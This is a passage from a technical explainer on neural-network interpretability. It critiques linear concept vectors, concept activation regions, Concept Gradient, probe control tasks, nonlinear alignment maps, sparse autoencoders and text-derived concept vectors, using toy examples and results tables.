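| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Switching from single symbols to pairs is a change of label, like switching from "black" to "mine" in Othello. This change made the linear explanation work for the network with 256 activations but not for the two smallest. For those, the evidence suggests that neither a single direction nor a separate subspace works. A standard nonlinear probe also failed on the network with 64 activations. The probes that worked had to identify one symbol at a time and remove it from the memory before reading the next.

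The intervention based on size also worked on the largest networks, even though they have a subspace for each position. As with steering, a successful intervention doesn't prove that the network uses the encoding the researchers had in mind.

It's unclear how much this matters for larger models. The code suits a memory that a network reads in order, and Csordás and colleagues didn't test whether transformers use anything similar. They point out that large language models also have to fit many features into relatively few activations, but in their experiment the larger networks used linear codes.

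### What every one-vector method inherits

CAVs, mean-difference vectors, FastCAV, boundary vectors and the usual steering vectors all reduce a concept to one direction. If no single direction represents the concept, switching between these methods won't help. Neither will collecting more photos, removing the effect of noise or smoothing the TCAV score, because these improve the estimate of a vector that can't represent the concept.

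These methods also return a vector for almost any set of examples, so the failure is easy to miss. In the stripes example, the mean difference of (0.2, 0.2) is short compared with the distances between the animals, which is a warning sign, but scaling the vector to length 1 removes that sign.

If one direction captures only part of a concept, the vector leaves out whatever is perpendicular to it. For example, a test along Monday's direction can't detect that a network treats Tuesday and Sunday differently. If the direction depends on the context, the vector reflects the contexts in the examples used to compute it, and its effect may reverse in others.

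A useful check is to compute the vector separately for different kinds of examples and compare the results before averaging them. For stripes, the vector from tigers and lions points in the opposite direction to the one from zebras and cows. For factual answers, one could compare ordinary conversations with role-play. If the vectors differ by more than sampling error would explain, their average may not describe any of the groups. But an analyst can only compare groups someone has thought to separate, and similar vectors in those groups don't guarantee that the direction will hold for other examples.

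## Replacing the vector with a region or a nonlinear function

A concept may have no single direction in activation space. Two methods from 2022 therefore replace the vector, one with a region of that space and the other with a nonlinear function. Both keep the labelled examples, so any fault that remains can't be due to the single direction alone.

### Concept activation regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace linear separability with a weaker requirement, which they call concept smoothness. Activation space must be divisible into two parts, one with most of the concept examples and one with most of the negative examples. Points close together in a dense area must belong to the same part. Each part can consist of several separate pieces, and a flat boundary is a special case.

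To measure closeness they use a kernel, a function that is large for nearby points and small for distant ones. Their usual choice is a Gaussian:

k(a, a′) = exp(−γ² ‖a − a′‖²)

Here ‖a − a′‖ is the distance between two points and γ sets how quickly the value falls with distance. The concept density at a point a is then

ρ(a) = average of k(a, a′) over the concept examples − average of k(a, a′) over the negative examples

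A positive density means that concept examples are more common nearby.

In the earlier stripes example, tigers were at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). With γ = 1, the density is 0.48 at the tigers and zebras and −0.48 at the lions and cows. It is positive wherever a₁ and a₂ have the same sign, so the striped region is two opposite quarters of the plane. That region classifies all four animals correctly, which no linear classifier can do.

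Computing the density means comparing a point with every example. To save time, Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector machine with the same kernel, which needs only some of the examples and gives a curved boundary. The points on its concept side form the concept activation region, or CAR. They then count:

TCAR score = (number of the class's photos inside the region) ÷ (number of the class's photos)

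They tested regions on handwritten digits (MNIST), heartbeat recordings (ECG) and bird photos (CUB), with 200 concept examples and 200 negative examples per concept. The regions classified new examples more accurately than linear probes did, especially in the last layers. This fits Cover's formula, because those layers have fewer activations. In the bird network's penultimate layer, the regions' average accuracy was 93%.

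### What the TCAR score measures

Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared the scores with human annotations. For each class and concept, they calculated the share of the class's examples that show the concept. The table gives each score's correlation with this share.

| Dataset | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| ECG | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CUB | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This test favours TCAR, because the TCAR score is itself an estimate of that share. Suppose a region contains 90% of the examples with the concept and 10% of those without it, in every class. If s is the true share, the TCAR score is

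0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s

This is a straight line, so the correlation is exactly 1, even though the region misclassifies a tenth of the examples.

TCAV is meant to test whether moving the activations towards the concept raises the class output, whereas the TCAR score doesn't involve the output at all. It would stay the same if all the later layers were replaced with random ones. For the earlier network whose zebra output depended only on grass, the TCAR score of stripes is 1 because all zebras have stripes, even though adding stripes doesn't affect the output.

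TCAR measures association, so a high correlation with the annotations doesn't show that it explains the network better than TCAV does. Crabbé and van der Schaar criticize TCAV for linking American crows to yellow wings. That link is probably wrong, but the share of crows with yellow wings doesn't show how the network would respond to yellow.

They also computed both scores at the penultimate layer, where the TCAV score for a raw class output can only be 0 or 1. With predicted probabilities, the gradients can differ between photos, but photos with the same predictions still get the same sign. A fairer comparison would measure the share of the class's photos on the positive side of the linear probe's boundary. Both scores would then estimate the same quantity, and any difference would come from the shape of the boundary.

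An appendix to the paper proposes a measure of sensitivity that uses the gradient of the concept density as a local concept vector, which can differ from photo to photo. If the kernel is a plain dot product, the density is a · (μ₊ − μ₋), so the local vector is the mean-difference vector everywhere.

With a Gaussian kernel, the local vector points towards where concept examples are more common, which isn't always where the concept is stronger. For a tiger photo at (0.5, 0.5), the local vector is (0.37, 0.37). The tiger output is a₁ + a₂, so its sensitivity is 0.74. For a photo at (1.5, 1.5), beyond the centre of the tigers, the local vector points back towards the centre and the sensitivity is −0.60. An analyst would conclude that stripes lower the tiger output for the more extreme tiger.

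### Concept Gradient

Bai and colleagues address the same question as TCAV but represent the concept differently. They train a nonlinear function g(a) to predict the concept from the activations, then measure how much the class output h(a) changes when g increases slightly.

With a single activation, the chain rule gives the answer, h′(a) ÷ g′(a). With many activations, different steps can raise g by the same amount. For example, one step might change only the colour of an object, and another might change its shape as well. Bai and colleagues choose the shortest step. A small step Δ changes g by about ∇g · Δ, so the shortest step that would raise g by 1 at this rate points along the gradient:

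Δ = ∇g ÷ ‖∇g‖²

The output then changes at the rate

CG(a) = ∇h(a) · ∇g(a) ÷ ‖∇g(a)‖²

Now suppose g is linear, so that g(a) = w · a + b. Its gradient is w at every point, and the CAV is v = w ÷ ‖w‖. The formula becomes

CG(a) = ∇h(a) · w ÷ ‖w‖² = S(a) ÷ ‖w‖

where S(a) is the conceptual sensitivity. The two differ only by a positive factor, so they have the same sign for every photo, and counting positive signs gives the same TCAV score.

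A nonlinear g can handle the stripes example. The function g(a) = a₁a₂ is 1 for striped animals and −1 for the others, and its gradient is (a₂, a₁). At the tigers, the gradients of g and of the tiger output are both (1, 1), so CG is 2 ÷ 2 = 1. At the zebras, both gradients are (−1, −1), so CG is 1 again. Stripes therefore raise both outputs, although the mean-difference vector was zero.

### How well Concept Gradient works

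In one experiment, Bai and colleagues compared Concept Gradient with CAVs on artificial data for which they knew the true effects. Each of two concepts was a sine function of one input, and the output was a weighted sum of the concepts, with weights of 0.36 and 0.23. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for Concept Gradient and between 0.035 and 0.066 for CAVs, depending on the layer. Units may explain part of this gap, because a CAV is scaled to length 1 and its sensitivity therefore isn't the effect of a one-unit change in the concept.

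The main experiment used bird photos with 112 attributes. For each photo, Bai and colleagues ranked the attributes by their scores and computed recall@30, the share of the bird's actual attributes that appear in the top 30. A random ranking would get about 27%.

| Network | TCAV | Concept Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 73% | 98% |
| ResNet-50 | 61% | 98% |
| VGG16 | 72% | 98% |

According to the paper's introduction, the best recall@30 was 6% higher than with CAVs and the average over layers was 30% higher. The gaps in the table are much wider, at 25 to 36 percentage points, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two sets of figures.

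This test has the same weakness as the one for TCAR, because it rewards a method for listing attributes that the bird has, whether or not the network uses them. The problem shows up in another comparison in the paper, where Bai and colleagues tried a joint version of Concept Gradient that measures the effect of one concept while holding the others constant. Suppose the output is a₁ + a₂, one concept is a₁ and another is a₁ + 0.1a₂. Measured separately, the concepts have effects of 1 and 1.09, but measured jointly they have effects of −9 and 10, because the output equals −9 times the first concept plus 10 times the second.

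On the bird photos, the joint version's recall@30 was only 31%, barely above chance. Bai and colleagues recommend the separate version because it matches human judgement better, but low recall doesn't show that the joint version is wrong about the network. The separate version also leaves concepts entangled. In the small example, it gives two concepts nearly equal scores even though they have opposite effects when each is varied with the other held constant.

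The scores also depend on how one trains g. Bai and colleagues start from a copy of the network they want to explain and train it further to predict the concepts. When they started from a network trained on general photos, g's accuracy on the concepts fell only from 97% to 92%, but recall@30, measured at the input layer, fell from 87% to 58%. When they explained an Inception network with a ResNet-50 as the concept function, recall was 54%. Linear probes have a simpler version of this problem, as the toy layer with several possible boundaries showed. Starting from a copy might also make the gradients agree because the two networks begin with the same weights, not because of the concept.

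The teams that developed these methods reported all of these results in 2022. Wenkmann and Garreau later included concept regions in their test and found the scores fairly stable, but stable scores can still be wrong.

### When the probe computes the concept

In the stripes example, g multiplies a₁ by a₂, which the network itself may never do. A flexible probe can combine several things the network represents into a concept that the network doesn't represent, and we can't tell from the probe's accuracy whether it has done this. The nonlinear probes for black and white discs in Othello probably worked this way.

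Crabbé and van der Schaar's medical case study has this problem too. They trained a small network to predict whether men with prostate cancer would die of it, then fitted classifiers to its activations to detect the five grades doctors use to judge how likely the cancer is to spread. The classifiers were 90–100% accurate, and Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the network had learned the grades on its own. But the grade follows from two test results called Gleason scores, both of which were inputs to the network. A classifier trained on the inputs, or on the activations of an untrained network, might have done just as well. The study's classifiers used a linear kernel, so restricting a classifier to a flat boundary doesn't rule this out.

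### Control tasks

Training a probe on meaningless labels can show how much it can do by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this with ELMo, an early language model, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 categories. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and used it wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this only by memorising a category for each word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

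| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points better at memorising random labels. Its slightly higher accuracy is therefore no reason to think that ELMo represents parts of speech nonlinearly. But the linear probe also learned most of the random labels, so making a probe linear doesn't prevent memorisation.

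A control task would also be useful for the bird photos, where each attribute's label comes from a majority vote within a species. A classifier could get the attributes right by recognising the species and remembering its label. Suppose half of the 200 species have an attribute. With 400 training photos, each species appears twice on average, and about 14% of the species don't appear at all. A classifier that recognised every species, remembered the labels it had seen and guessed the rest would be about 93% accurate, the same as the average accuracy Crabbé and van der Schaar report for their regions. This estimate is rough because no real network recognises every species. A control task that gave each species a random label would show how much of the reported accuracy comes from memorisation.

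*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control task doesn't resemble language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, so the best model for the task is one that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74% accuracy on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe tested, although other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

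High selectivity also doesn't rule out confounds. If stripes and grass often appear together in the data, a probe trained on "striped" could detect grass instead. It would still do well on "striped" and badly on random labels, so it would be highly selective. High selectivity therefore doesn't show that the activations genuinely encode the property, although the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets it that way.

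A control task can address a confound if it is designed to do so. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether activations from a model's written reasoning would help it answer a question directly. Activations from earlier in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffled the real labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still did better than their controls.

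For "striped", one could shuffle the "striped" labels separately among photos with grass and photos without it. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can use grass but not stripes, so the real probe's advantage over it shows how much the real probe detects beyond grass. This works for linear and nonlinear probes, but only for labelled confounds.

### Flexible maps can pass causal tests

Researchers often respond to doubts about probes by intervening on the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that intervening does not resolve these doubts if the method for translating between activations and concepts is too flexible.

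They study causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a given algorithm. One of their tasks is to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm first works out whether the person introduced first or second is giving the mango, then names the other one. To test whether a language model does this, one proceeds as follows:

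1. Run the model on this sentence and on a second one in which the person introduced first is the giver.
2. Use an invertible function, called an alignment map, to translate the activations at one layer into a new set of numbers, some of which are supposed to stand for who is giving.
3. Replace those numbers for the first sentence with the ones from the second.
4. Translate back, let the model finish, and check whether it now answers "Kristi".

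Training adjusts the alignment map so that the check succeeds as often as possible, and new sentences then measure its accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, then for any algorithm that solves the task, some map passes the test perfectly. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, different inputs always lead to different activations, every layer can produce every output, the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers, and the network solves the task. Roughly, a flexible enough map can identify the input from its activations, work out what the algorithm would do, and choose new activations that lead to the required output. The map is then carrying out the algorithm itself, although passing the test is taken as evidence that the network does.

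In their experiments, this happened even without the last assumption. With the most flexible maps, language models with random weights, which can't do the task, passed the test 100% of the time. With a linear map, the largest model came close to 100% only after full training, and its results roughly followed its ability to do the task.

Sutter and colleagues note that their proof shows only that a suitable map exists. The proof relies on an extreme form of overfitting and doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data. But the 100% result was measured on new sentences, so simply memorising the training sentences can't explain it.

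Adding or removing a concept with a single vector is an informative test partly because the vector is too simple to do the task itself. Success with a large nonlinear function is much weaker evidence, because the function could be doing the task.

*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps also imitate the variable the researcher is looking for by connecting unrelated features. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends more flexible maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers check for these false connections.

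### Limiting a probe without making it linear

A nonlinear probe can still be too weak to compute a concept that the network hasn't already computed. Hewitt and Liang's probe with only 10 hidden units was almost as accurate as their probe with 1,000, but much worse at memorising. Penalising large weights or using fewer training examples could also help. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes but didn't reliably help. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations. This accounts for the probe's complexity without the tuning that control tasks require.

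Sutter and colleagues' results support this reply to some extent. One- and two-layer nonlinear maps reached perfect accuracy only later in the model's training, whereas an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. So the accuracy of a small nonlinear map can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. Sutter and colleagues seem right that there is no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, but in practice an analyst could rule out any probe or map that works equally well on an untrained network.

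Another option is to limit the classifier's complexity to that of the network's later layers. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, give the concept classifier the same structure as the layers after the activations and start its training from those layers' weights. They argue that if this classifier can't detect a concept, the later layers can't either, so the concept can't affect the output. This limit is sensible, but training could also fail because there are too few examples. And a successful classifier shows only that layers of this kind could extract the concept, not that the network's own layers do.

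Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili then call a concept necessary for a class if every input the network assigns to the class has the concept, and sufficient if the network assigns every input with the concept to the class. Unlike TCAR, these definitions depend on the network's predictions, but they still measure only whether the concept and the prediction occur together. If all zebra photos show stripes, stripes count as necessary even for a network that recognises zebras by the grass.

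### Faults that remain without the single direction

Replacing the vector with a region or a nonlinear function doesn't remove confounds from the concept examples. Let a₁ represent stripes and a₂ grass, and suppose all the concept examples are at (1, 1) and all the negatives at (0, 0). The concept density is positive at points closer to (1, 1) than to (0, 0), which are those where a₁ + a₂ is more than 1. A photo at (0, 1.2), with plenty of grass and no stripes, is therefore inside the "striped" region. The region's boundary is perpendicular to the mean-difference vector, so in this case the region and the vector have the same fault. A nonlinear concept function trained on these examples couldn't separate stripes from grass either. Crabbé and van der Schaar report that their explanations are robust to changes in the background, which is encouraging, but showing that regions do better than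 linear probes would require comparing them on the same confounded photos.

Concept Gradient also inherits the problem with noise, because the gradient of a concept function is a filter. In the earlier example with stripes and brightness, the best classifier is already linear, so a nonlinear function wouldn't improve on it, and Concept Gradient gets the same wrong sign as the CAV.

The scale of the activations still matters, since both methods depend on distances. Rotating or shifting all the activations doesn't change regions with a Gaussian kernel, but stretching some of them does. For Concept Gradient, stretching changes which step is the shortest. For example, if the concept is a₁ + a₂ and the output is a₁, the score is 0.5. Doubling a₁ and adjusting both functions to keep their values the same lowers the score to 0.2. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how the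 network represents its input, and leave a version that doesn't to future work.

TCAR avoids the problem with noise because it only has to detect the concept, and a filter is the right tool for that.

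## Directions found without training a probe on labelled examples

Concept regions and nonlinear concept functions still use labelled examples, but they don't represent a concept as a single direction. Sparse autoencoders, matrix factorisation and vectors derived from text produce directions without a probe trained on labelled photos. Some of the faults that labelled photos cause still return when an analyst names the directions, and others return through the data that replaces the photos.

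### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce a layer's activations from a few active units. It often has many times more units than the layer has activations. For each input it goes through three steps:

1. **Encode.** Each unit computes a score, wᵢ · a + bᵢ, just as a linear probe does.
2. **Keep a few units.** Negative scores become zero, which leaves the unit's activity, zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · a + bᵢ). In a version called Top-K, only the K highest scores survive.
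3. **Reconstruct.** Each active unit adds its own direction dᵢ in proportion to its activity, so the reconstruction is â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c, where c is a constant offset.

Training minimises the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Top-K needs no penalty because it limits the number of active units directly.

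Each unit has both a filter, wᵢ, and a pattern, dᵢ. If the units' activities are held fixed, fitting the dᵢ means predicting the activations from those activities, which is the regression that yields patterns. Noise therefore doesn't tilt dᵢ the way it tilts a probe's weights. The scale of the activations still matters, because doubling the scale of one activation quadruples its contribution to the squared reconstruction error.

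The penalty shrinks activities and sets weak ones to zero. If only one unit is active, with a direction of length 1, and the concept has strength s, then the loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = s − λ/2. With λ = 1, stripes of strength 3 give an activity of 2.5, and stripes of strength 0.4 give an activity of 0. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) suggests that this shrinking may blur the contrast between strong and moderate signs of a concept.

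The penalty can also merge concepts. Suppose stripes add (3, 0) to the activations and grass adds (0, 4), so a striped animal on grass is at (3, 4). Two separate units would need activities of 3 and 4, a total of 7, while one unit with the direction (0.6, 0.8) reproduces the same point with an activity of 5. If stripes and grass usually occur together in the autoencoder's training data, the penalty favours the combined unit. This confound comes from the training data rather than from the analyst's own photos.

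### The earlier counterpart in vision

Researchers were finding directions in image networks without concept labels before sparse autoencoders became popular. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, trace these methods from clustering to matrix factorisation. For the latter, the analyst stacks the activations of many image patches into a matrix A, with one row per patch, and looks for two smaller matrices such that

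A ≈ UV

Each row of V is a direction, and each row of U lists how much of each direction one patch contains. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which the methods ICE and CRAFT use, allows no negative entries. Directions can therefore add but not cancel, so they tend to correspond to parts of objects. This factorisation doesn't work on networks with negative activations, such as vision transformers.

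ICE and CRAFT usually find a few directions for each output class, using only images of that class. A sparse autoencoder learns one large set of directions for all inputs. All three methods produce directions without names.

### Naming a unit brings the examples back

An analyst can find a unit for "striped" by comparing each unit's average activity on striped photos with its average on other photos and picking the unit with the largest difference. This is again a mean difference, computed on units instead of activations.

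Suppose one unit has an activity of 1 in 70% of the striped photos and 0 in all other photos. Another has an activity of 1 whenever there is grass, which appears in 90% of the striped photos and 10% of the others. The difference in mean activity between striped and other photos is 0.7 for the first unit and 0.8 for the second, so the analyst picks the grass unit and calls it "striped". The photos can therefore still lead the analyst to choose the wrong vector, even though they no longer change the direction of the vector itself.

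*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a sparse autoencoder unit that distinguished ChatGPT's texts from human ones with an AUC of 0.82. (The AUC is the probability that an example with the property scores above one without it, so 0.5 is chance.) But the unit responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers also checked which words in other texts activated an ordinary logistic regression classifier, and found that it had picked up the same clue.

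An analyst can instead start from a unit and look at the inputs that activate it most, or ask a language model to describe those inputs. These descriptions can also be wrong. One unit detected places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Still, autoencoder units have an advantage over a probe, whose vector can mix stripes and grass without any sign of the mixture. If the autoencoder has learned a unit for each, an analyst can inspect them separately.

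### What one unit can separate

A unit is active where wᵢ · a + bᵢ is positive, which is one side of a flat boundary. With a free choice of weights, one unit can therefore do exactly what a linear probe can do, and it fails on the same concepts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, state the condition in terms of convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between any two points in the region. One unit can separate a concept if and only if

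the convex hull of the concept's activations doesn't meet the closed convex hull of all the others

"Closed" means that the hull includes its boundary. The condition is necessary because the score of a weighted average is the weighted average of the scores. If all striped points have positive scores and all other points have scores of zero or less, the same is true of every point in their respective hulls, so the hulls cannot share a point.

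In the earlier stripes example, tigers are at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). The line from tigers to zebras crosses the line from lions to cows at (0, 0), so no single unit can detect stripes.

Several units can do more if the analyst counts a concept as present only when all of them are active. Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite set of units can then separate a concept if and only if its convex hull avoids the other points themselves, including any points they come arbitrarily close to. Lions and cows aren't on the line between tigers and zebras, so this works for stripes:

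| Animal | Score of unit 1: 1 − a₁ + a₂ | Score of unit 2: 1 + a₁ − a₂ | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Zebra | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Lion | −1 | 3 | no |
| Cow | 3 | −1 | no |

Unit 1 excludes lions and unit 2 excludes cows. Neither would look like a stripes unit if an analyst inspected it alone.

These results show what suitable units could do, but training may not find such units. The two units have the same activities for tigers as for zebras, so they can't reconstruct both. Four units, one for each animal, would reproduce every photo with a single active unit, which suits the sparsity penalty much better. The analyst would find a tiger unit and a zebra unit, and could call an animal striped if either is active. But these two units have opposite directions that add up to zero, so there is still no vector for adding stripes.

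### Concepts inside other concepts

A plain horse at (0, 0) would lie halfway between tigers and zebras. Every set of jointly active units that includes tigers and zebras also includes the points between them, so it would include the horse. When one concept is part of a broader one, as "striped animal" is part of "animal", other examples of the broader concept can easily lie between examples of the narrower one. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that a larger autoencoder with more specific units won't always solve the problem for nested concepts.

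Exact separation can fail even when there is no gap to bridge. Suppose stripes vary continuously in strength from 0 to 10 and "strongly striped" means at least 8. Photos that aren't strongly striped can then have strengths arbitrarily close to 8. The failure is harmless in this case because a unit with a threshold just below 8 makes very few mistakes.

The proofs cover units that each have their own threshold. In the Top-K version, a unit also has to score higher than competing units, so its active region can have a more complicated shape. Zhang and colleagues tested ten classes of photos and the five possible star ratings of Yelp reviews. With ordinary units, a combination scored best for 13 of the 15 concepts. When they also allowed Top-K units, a single Top-K unit scored best for 12.

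Sparsity causes a separate problem for nested concepts. Every word that starts with "st" also starts with "s", but activating a unit for each is less sparse than activating only one. Training for sparsity can therefore leave the broader unit inactive on some of the words it should cover, which researchers call feature absorption. In one autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2, the unit closest to "starts with s" missed 682 such tokens, and a unit for the fragment "st" was active on 306 of them. Nothing comparable in the training of a linear probe favours leaving out part of a concept.

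The units often didn't match the letters. Zhang and colleagues looked for the most specific unit that covered at least 70% of the tokens starting with a given letter, in 36 autoencoders. That unit closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The unit for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to detect a "b" near the start of a word. A rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so again the held-out score didn't reveal the mismatch.

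### Whether the units make better probes

If the units correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need fewer examples and make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They trained logistic regression on the activities of up to 128 units, choosing those whose average activity differed most between the two classes. For comparison, they applied five standard methods to the original activations.

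The researchers tested whether adding the autoencoder probe to an analyst's existing methods would improve results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. The autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding it slightly lowered the average test score. Adding it also gave no average gain when there were as few as two training examples or when the classes were very unequal in size. In a further test, they flipped up to half the labels and compared the autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, but found no advantage.

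The autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. For example, one unit detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English. On French translations, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the unit didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The units were narrower than the concepts. Confounds probably weren't the main cause, because removing units whose descriptions looked irrelevant raised the AUC on two tasks by only 0.02 and 0.05.

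In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a single autoencoder unit was only about as accurate as logistic regression overall. The unit seems to have an advantage on the quarter or so of sentences whose labels disagreed with the majority vote of three language models, because it agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did. But agreeing with the vote on those sentences means disagreeing with the original label, which random guessing would do half the time.

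This doesn't prove that the units are meaningless, because even perfect concept directions may do little to improve probing. But the result has held up so far. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a newer design on 113 tasks with probes of one, two or five units and found no gain over a standard autoencoder, although it compared only one pair of autoencoders in a small model. In AxBench, autoencoder directions were also worse than mean-difference vectors for steering.

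### Comparison with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an autoencoder can look good without learning meaningful directions. They kept parts of it at or near their random starting values and trained the rest:

| Measure | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions fit the units | 0.87 | 0.90 |
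| Probing with a few units | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact in a model without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

High scores on these measures therefore don't show that training found the network's own concepts. However, one of the partly random versions lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stays above 0.8. This limit is looser than it seems, because a vector with a similarity of 0.8 to a random direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful direction perpendicular to the random one.

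Artificial data gave clearer evidence because the true directions were known. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, Top-K, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequently active.

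This limitation is not inherited from linear probes, because someone who trains a probe for a rare concept can collect examples of it. An autoencoder is trained to reduce its average error, which a unit for a rare concept would hardly change. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than random directions, so the exact percentages may not apply to them.

### How faithful the explanations are

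Directions can reproduce a layer's activations well and still explain the network's output poorly. Kumar and Ahuja measured this for seven methods that find concepts without labels. Each method explains a class through a few directions and an importance score for each. To predict the class output, they multiplied the input's value on each direction by that direction's importance and added the results. They then compared the predicted probabilities with the network's own, using half the sum of the absolute differences, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible score.

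The formula was kept simple because a more complex one could compensate for a bad explanation. One earlier measure never used the importance numbers, so it gave a perfect score even when they were replaced with random ones.

The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 that recognises everyday objects, with five directions or subspaces per class.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Error in the probabilities | Same top class as the network |
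|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | sparse reconstruction | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | subspaces, with image segmentation | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | subspaces | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | non-negative matrix factorisation | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | repeated non-negative factorisation | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| C-SHAP | directions that preserve accuracy | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | singular value decomposition | 0.932 | 0.2% |
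| Random explanation | random directions and importance | 0.883 | 1.3% |

CRAFT usually picks the right class, but its error is about the same as a random explanation's. Factorisation methods do badly partly because they learn a class's directions only from images of that class, and those directions are then used to describe images of every other class too.

The sparse autoencoder did best here, but MCD had a lower error on a second task, predicting attributes of faces. The comparison covers only the last layer, where the true output is itself a weighted sum, and it doesn't include CAVs from labelled examples. It shows that an explanation can be unfaithful even when it is found without labels, but not whether labels would have helped.

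### Vectors from text

An image-text model offers a way to name a direction in advance. CLIP, the best-known one, learned from images and their captions to place both in a shared space, where a matching image and text lie close together. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, in *Text2Concept* (2023), use it to get concept vectors for other image networks:

1. Put the concept's name into standard phrases such as "a photo of…", run them through CLIP's text encoder and average the results to get a vector t.
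2. Run ordinary ImageNet photos through both the image network and CLIP, and train a linear map M that predicts CLIP's representation of each photo from the network's activations a.
3. Score a new photo by the similarity between t and Ma.

The map needs training only once, and each further concept then takes only a few words to specify. On photos with 28 labelled attributes, scores obtained this way had an average AUC of 0.8.

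No one collects striped photos, so a bad choice of concept photos or negatives can't distort the vector. But the method is closer to a probe than it looks. Leaving aside the scaling in the similarity, the score is

t · (Ma) = (Mᵀt) · a

so Mᵀt is a weight vector in the network's own activation space. If M minimises the squared error, this is exactly the vector one would get by training a linear regression to predict CLIP's score for "striped" from the activations. The method amounts to a linear probe with CLIP as the labeller.

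It therefore has the same problem as other filters. In the earlier example with stripes and brightness, if CLIP's score depended only on stripes, the weights would again point along (1, −0.8) instead of (1, 0). Training a map in the opposite direction, from CLIP to the network, would give something closer to a pattern. Moayeri and colleagues tried this and found it less effective, but they mainly judged how well the vectors recognised concepts, which is what filters are designed to do.

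Confounds can enter through CLIP's training data. If captions mention stripes mostly for animals on grass, CLIP's score for "striped" may rise with grass, and the regression will reproduce that error. The resulting vector also depends on the wording and on which photos the map learned from. Either CLIP or the network might recognise a concept that the other doesn't. An analyst who inspects only the vector can't tell CLIP's mistakes from the network's.

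### Vectors from a model's own vocabulary

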